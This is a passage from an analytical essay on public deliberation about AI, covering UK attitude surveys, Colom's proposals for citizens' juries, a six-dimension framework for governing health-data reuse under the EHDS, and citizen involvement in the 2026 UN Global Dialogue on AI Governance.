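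Findings from public deliberation and surveys need careful comparison even when they concern the same product. The innovation charity Nesta held workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks after discussing it, while 86 per cent of people in a separate survey thought it could improve services. Someone can expect an improvement and still think the risks too great, so the lower figure does not show that discussion put people off. UK government researchers had a similar problem when participants in a public dialogue found AI tools easy to use, but only 21 per cent of people in a survey felt confident using AI in daily life. The researchers thought this was probably because the two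 exercises framed "skills" differently.

### How consistent is the evidence?

Field Reid and colleagues describe public attitudes as consistent across studies and methods. Attitudes are consistent on broad points, such as the view that AI should be regulated, but less so on the choices a regulator has to make, as the dispute over explanations shows.

The studies are also less independent than one might assume from their number, because the institute ran or co-ran the national survey and the peer research as well as its own panels. Colom and her co-authors were partly reviewing their colleagues' work, and had connections to the survey themselves. *How do people feel about AI?*, a set of slides by Modhvadia, Sippy and colleagues about that survey and its successor, names Colom in its acknowledgements.

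Most of the evidence came from the UK, and much of the rest from other English-speaking countries. Few studies provided much evidence about minoritised groups. The 2023 survey had only 90 Black respondents among its 4,010, too few for reliable estimates, so its report gave no separate results by ethnicity. The review included one qualitative study on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The survey could not add evidence on these because its fieldwork began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review acknowledges these gaps, and Colom called for "more extensive and deeper research" when it came out, according to UKAuthority's *Review conveys that public is neutral on AI*.

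Later work has filled some of these gaps. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), another joint project by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024. Views of AI's benefits had changed little in two years, but concern had risen.

| Share of respondents who… | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| worry about AI that assesses welfare claims | 44% | 59% |
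| worry about robotic care assistants | 48% | 58% |
| worry about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| think AI that assesses cancer risk is beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| think police facial recognition is beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it | 62% | 72% |
| put accuracy before explanation | 10% | 8% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns against treating these changes as conclusive, since the two surveys sampled different people and the first left out Northern Ireland. Random sampling error alone can't explain the 15-point rise in concern about welfare, but the changes of two or three points may not reflect any real shift in opinion.

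The researchers recruited extra Black and Asian respondents, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills. This revealed that police use of facial recognition worried 57 per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The recruitment panel had only 353 Black members. The researchers invited all of them and 198 replied, which gives a margin of error of at least seven points by the formula above.

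By then 40 per cent of the public had used a large language model such as ChatGPT for at least one of the tasks in the survey. The review's 2023 account of the subject therefore describes a public with far less experience of these models. More people had used one, or were open to using one, to search for answers (67 per cent) than for help with job applications (53 per cent). This partly supports the review's early finding that people preferred to use such models for low-stakes work.

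A larger evidence review raises a harder problem for the claim that findings are consistent. The review was part of Public Voices in AI, a research project that had the institute as a partner and involved both Field Reid and Modhvadia. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, Susan Oman describes how she and Sara Cannizzaro examined 320 pieces of evidence, looking at who had done the research, why and how, as well as what people had told them. She reports that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find a positive public, while critics tended to find a worried one. If so, studies by like-minded researchers could agree because the researchers share assumptions, and adding more such studies would not correct any resulting error.

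Oman also found little evidence that properly included diverse populations. She describes "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a particular group to give the impression that it accepts a technology. In one case, researchers questioned only Black women, using wording that made support easy to find, and reported that Black women supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis. In their slides *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, Oman and Cannizzaro add that some researchers increase the number of marginalised people in a sample without designing or analysing the study around them.

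The geographical gap has not closed either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a broader review of polls and participatory research, still draws its survey findings mainly from North America and Europe.

More recent British polling is consistent with the juries' findings on oversight. TechRound's *Public don’t trust tech companies, reports find* gives a figure of 89 per cent support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, also from the institute's research. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that, in another of the institute's surveys from 2025, 60 per cent of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

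## Colom's proposals for giving deliberation influence over decisions

The Biometrics Council and the pandemic juries could only give advice, and the bodies they advised did not have to act on it. Colom wants institutions to build deliberation into how they make decisions. She makes the case across the 2023 evidence review, her podcast interview and two articles from 2025, which together form an argument with four steps.

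Colom's proposals start from the claim that decisions about AI distribute power. She told defn about harmful algorithms in the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, some of them used in decisions on childcare benefits and other social support. Whoever picked the data and variables helped decide who would get support.

From this she argues that the people affected by a decision have a claim to share in making it. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, name underpaid workers who help build AI systems, patients, teachers, and residents of drought-hit areas that host data centres. Not everyone will accept this step, since a regulator's choice of which medicines to approve affects almost everybody, yet few people feel wronged at having no part in it. The claim is stronger where people can't go elsewhere, as with a benefits office, or where those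 deciding gain from ignoring them.

The third step, that deliberation can produce informed judgements, has the best evidence. Jurors who accepted a system whose decisions were not explained in stroke care, but rejected one in criminal justice, had clearly thought about the difference between the two uses.

Finally, Colom argues that deliberation with no influence over the decision becomes participation washing. Field Reid and colleagues describe two versions of this, one in which an authority consults people as a formality and another in which it seeks their approval for a decision it has largely made. They add that governments' unwillingness to carry out recommendations is one reason these exercises fail, and that participants may stop trusting them. A jury used in this way can be worse than none, because the authority can cite it against its critics.

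It is less clear how much influence Colom thinks a jury should have over a decision. The review recommends institutional commitment, which could mean a duty to reply, while the 2025 article calls for "shared decision-making", which would mean giving jurors some power over the decision. A duty to reply is easier to secure, but it doesn't prevent washing, since an authority can reject every recommendation with a short reply and proceed as before.

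### Permanent assemblies

Making deliberation permanent is one way to make it harder to ignore. Field Reid and colleagues point to several places that have tried this. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of 24 residents drawn by lot, rather than politicians, chooses the subjects for a series of citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and explain any it rejects. This comes closest to the duty to respond that Colom's argument depends on.

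Paris and the London borough of Newham also have standing assemblies. The Paris assembly drafted a bill on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024. Bogotá ran a series of assemblies, each taking up the work of the one before. Ireland has no permanent assembly, but its government has convened one after another. The one that discussed abortion led to the 2018 referendum that lifted a constitutional ban.

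The review does not claim that all of these have worked. Its one global example is the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which brought together 100 people from around the world. Independent evaluators thought the assembly had become "a potential player in global climate governance", but they found that it struggled to influence the institutions, which had no obligation to it.

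### A framework for reusing health data

Colom and Marta Poblet, who has written on democracy and linked data, have worked out Colom's ideas in most detail for health data. They use the example of the European Health Data Space (EHDS), the EU's legal framework for access to health data and its reuse. It came into force in March 2025, but the rules on reuse will not apply to most kinds of data until March 2029. Each EU country must set up a Health Data Access Body, which will decide whether a researcher, company or ministry may use records that hospitals and others collected for a different purpose.

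Colom and Poblet argue that individual consent, the usual safeguard for personal data, is not enough here for two reasons. Data about one person often reveals information about others who have not consented. Patients who consent during treatment also cannot foresee every later use of their data, and by the time it is reused, the information about why and how a hospital collected it may be lost. The EHDS lets people opt out of reuse, but this still relies on individual choice.

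They propose asking about six "dimensions" together. They compare the result to a polytope, a shape such as a polygon or polyhedron that can have any number of dimensions, because it looks different from every side. The table lists their six dimensions and applies them to an invented request. In this example, a software company asks an access body for records, held in three countries, of 6,000 people with sickle cell disease to train an AI system that predicts attacks of severe pain.

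| Dimension | What it covers | In the invented request |
|---|---|---|
| Type and meaning of data | Kinds of data, the rules for access to them, and what they mean to people | Hospital records and genetic tests |
| Governance instruments | Laws, codes, standards, policies and ethical principles | EU and national law, the access body's conditions, hospital guidelines |
| Scale | Micro (a hospital or data cooperative), meso (a country) or macro (several countries) | All three |
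| Models of democracy | Deliberation, voting, petitions, campaigning for rights, consensus within an organisation | A standing citizens' jury, with patient groups free to campaign |
| Who participates | Who has a say, who is missing, and who may gain or lose | Patients, relatives and other members of the public |
| Stage of the reuse cycle | Identifying a need, access, governance, management, monitoring and evaluation | A different group or question at each stage |

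Sickle cell disease is inherited, and a diagnosis almost always means that both parents carry a faulty gene. The parents therefore have a stake in the data request even though it doesn't name them. For this reason, the jury might reserve a third of its seats for patients and relatives.

Before the company applies, patient boards at the hospitals could discuss whether predicting attacks is the right aim. Patients might care more about getting pain relief quickly when they reach hospital. At the access stage, the national jury could recommend approval on condition that insurers can't use the system and that it is tested to see how well it works for patients in each country. The access body would have to accept each condition or publish its reasons for refusing. A year later, the jury would see the test results. If the three countries had set conflicting conditions, somebody would have to settle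 the conflict at EU level.

Suppose 900 of the 6,000 patients opt out, many of them because hospitals have treated them badly. The company trains its system on the other 5,100, and hospitals use it on everyone, including the 900. Opting out kept their records private but gave them no say over the system, which may also work less well for people like them. Including them on the jury would give them some influence over it.

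The EHDS does not require any such jury. Colom and Poblet suggest that a standing jury could help oversee each access body. They point to a 2024 citizens' committee in France, which made 52 recommendations on digital health and on fitting the EHDS into French law. The OECD reports that the government included at least half of them in its strategies. This does not mean that practice has changed, but it is more evidence of influence than there is for the Biometrics Council.

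The framework is more useful for generating questions than for choosing between them. The EHDS lists 17 categories of data for reuse. Combining those with the framework's three scales and five stages gives 17 × 3 × 5 = 255 situations, even without the other three dimensions. No access body could hold a separate deliberation for each, so in practice a jury would have to set conditions for whole classes of request. Colom and Poblet say that their list is open, draws on their own earlier work and still needs case studies. They also mention that the amount of power participants hold could be a dimension of its own, which seems too important to leave optional in an argument that begins with power.

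### What the UN did with her two requests

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual forum, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies it with evidence. Days after the UN launched both in September 2025, Davies and Colom asked for the Panel to cover social and environmental impacts and public attitudes to AI, and to include members who know about these subjects. They also asked for the Dialogue to have a permanent way to involve citizens. Their suggestions included feeding the results of local discussions into the Dialogue, asking citizens to review its meetings, and having citizen rapporteurs attend them.

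By the time of the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN had met much of the first request. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has sections on human rights and democracy, on culture and child safety, and on environmental effects. The Panel's 40 members include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the journalist Maria Ressa, who is co-chair. But public attitudes have no section of their own in the report's table of contents and are not among the subjects the Panel names for its next briefs. This omission matters because the Public Voices in AI review found that research on attitudes is uneven, and the Panel could have identified which studies were good, though member states can still give it new tasks.

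There is no sign that the article caused any of this. The General Assembly had created the Panel before Davies and Colom wrote it, and others were also pressing for broad membership.

The second request went largely unmet. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that over 3,000 people took part in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the non-government participants as the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community. Citizens chosen by lottery fit none of these groups. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement, none of which is a citizens' mechanism.

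Even organised groups had trouble being heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented and that governments had little direct exchange with other participants. The consultations beforehand were more open. Aneja and Gupta report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, but they could not tell how far the UN would use these suggestions.

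### The citizens' track

Davies took the second request further in a white paper with Octavia Field Reid, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson, which they launched at an official side event in Geneva. Colom did not co-write it. The paper proposes a "citizens' track" with three parts, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Community assemblies would deliberate locally, global bodies would involve the public from above, and "docking points" would connect the two. Davies explains in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that a docking point is a place in the official process where leaders commit to hearing and considering what the assemblies conclude.

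The proposal is accompanied by a collection of more than 80 past exercises on AI. According to the University of Sheffield, these involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. That is an average of about 2,500 people each, so some must have been far larger than a jury and were probably much less intensive. The figures show that many people will take part, but not whether anyone in power acted on what they said.

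The organisers hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In notes from the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) said the next steps had no dedicated budget. Holding even 200 assemblies between then and the meeting would have meant about five a week. The docking points depend on the UN and on the two new co-chairs, whom the General Assembly's president appointed in October.

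A docking point would also connect citizens to a forum with little power. Aneja and Gupta note that the Dialogue cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States stayed away. The main idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing efforts to govern AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says this could help countries agree on shared terms and safety baselines but could not bind the US or China. It also calls for safeguards against corporate influence if the UN holds the Dialogue alongside industry events. Citizens could gain a formal place in this process and still have little influence over the companies whose decisions they want to change.

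### Do mini-publics leave power where it is?

Some political theorists think the problem is mini-publics themselves. Jurors attend as individuals, picked for their age or region, and when the jury ends they have no organisation, such as a trade union or a party, to fight for what they recommended. The format also encourages agreement, while many disputes about AI are conflicts of interest, for example between a warehouse's owners and the workers its software monitors. On this view, a jury can turn such a conflict into a list of sensible suggestions without addressing who owns the technology, and adding more assemblies, or using AI to run them more cheaply, would only repeat the problem on a larger scale.

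These critics cite the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds as evidence. Researchers who attended it found its recommendations very friendly to business, with calls for close cooperation between governments and companies. Technology firms have also begun to sponsor deliberations, and the critics suspect them of doing so to appear democratic. Davies and Colom think industry could help pay for citizens' input to the UN, but they also warn of co-option.

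One panel is weak evidence that the format makes participants less critical. Its members may have liked what companies were offering, or heard too few critics. The Biometrics Council was also a mini-public, and its members proposed prison sentences and fines larger than the profits from selling data. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what happens after the deliberation, because Council members had no means of pressing those demands on the government.

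In October 2024, the hosts of the podcast defn asked Colom how anyone could stop people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from ignoring democratic institutions. She said there are "many fronts", and did not claim that assemblies could do it alone. She began with regulation such as the EU's AI Act, which singles out high-risk uses. She also wanted audits throughout a system's life, beginning with the question of what problem it is meant to solve. Public bodies could write conditions into their contracts, so that a council would not buy a system until it had passed certain tests. Workers could organise, and companies could become more democratic internally, as the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras has proposed. Colom also mentioned a global assembly on data and AI, and guidelines to help companies involve the public in design. She admitted that appealing to companies to see the benefits might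 sound "a bit naive", and that governments were struggling to keep up with the technology.

Colom's proposals are a good answer to the charge that she expects too much of juries. Regulation and contracts can be enforced, unlike a jury's recommendations, and a union can keep up pressure after a jury has finished. But each tool has limited reach. Contract conditions apply only to what public bodies buy, and most of the people who use conversational AI, over a billion every week according to the Scientific Panel, did not get it from a public body. Workers can resist a harmful project, but their interests do not always match the public's. Colom told the hosts that The Data Tank did not work on organising workers, so that part of her plan depends on others.

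Colom does not explain how her proposals connect. For example, a jury's conclusions could become criteria in a purchasing contract or the standard for an audit, and would then have consequences even if no minister replied. Her work with Poblet is close to this idea because it treats laws, codes and standards as things the public might help write, but it does not mention contracts or audits, or set out a procedure.

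Speed is a problem for any such procedure. The Biometrics Council met over nine months. The Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least once during a nine-month jury. A standing assembly saves time on recruitment and organisation, but its members still need time to learn. It is probably better suited to lasting questions, such as who may use health records, than to the risks of a particular model.

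Money is the next difficulty. For the UK data regulator's three evening meetings in 2022, payments to the 30 members alone came to £3,900. If 200 community assemblies each paid their members the same amount, they would spend £780,000, not including facilitators or interpreters. Governments and AI companies could easily afford that, but the assemblies are supposed to hold them to account.

The hardest question is who may refuse a recommendation. If nobody may, a few dozen unelected people can overrule a parliament, but Colom says in her fourth step that the exercise is likely to become washing if the authority may refuse freely. Ireland avoided this problem by letting all its voters decide, which suits a constitutional question but not a stream of requests for hospital records. Ostbelgien's rule that politicians must give reasons is the most practical model for an access body, but somebody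 still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. Colom and Poblet don't say who would do this in the sickle cell case, though it could be a court, a parliamentary committee or the jury itself.
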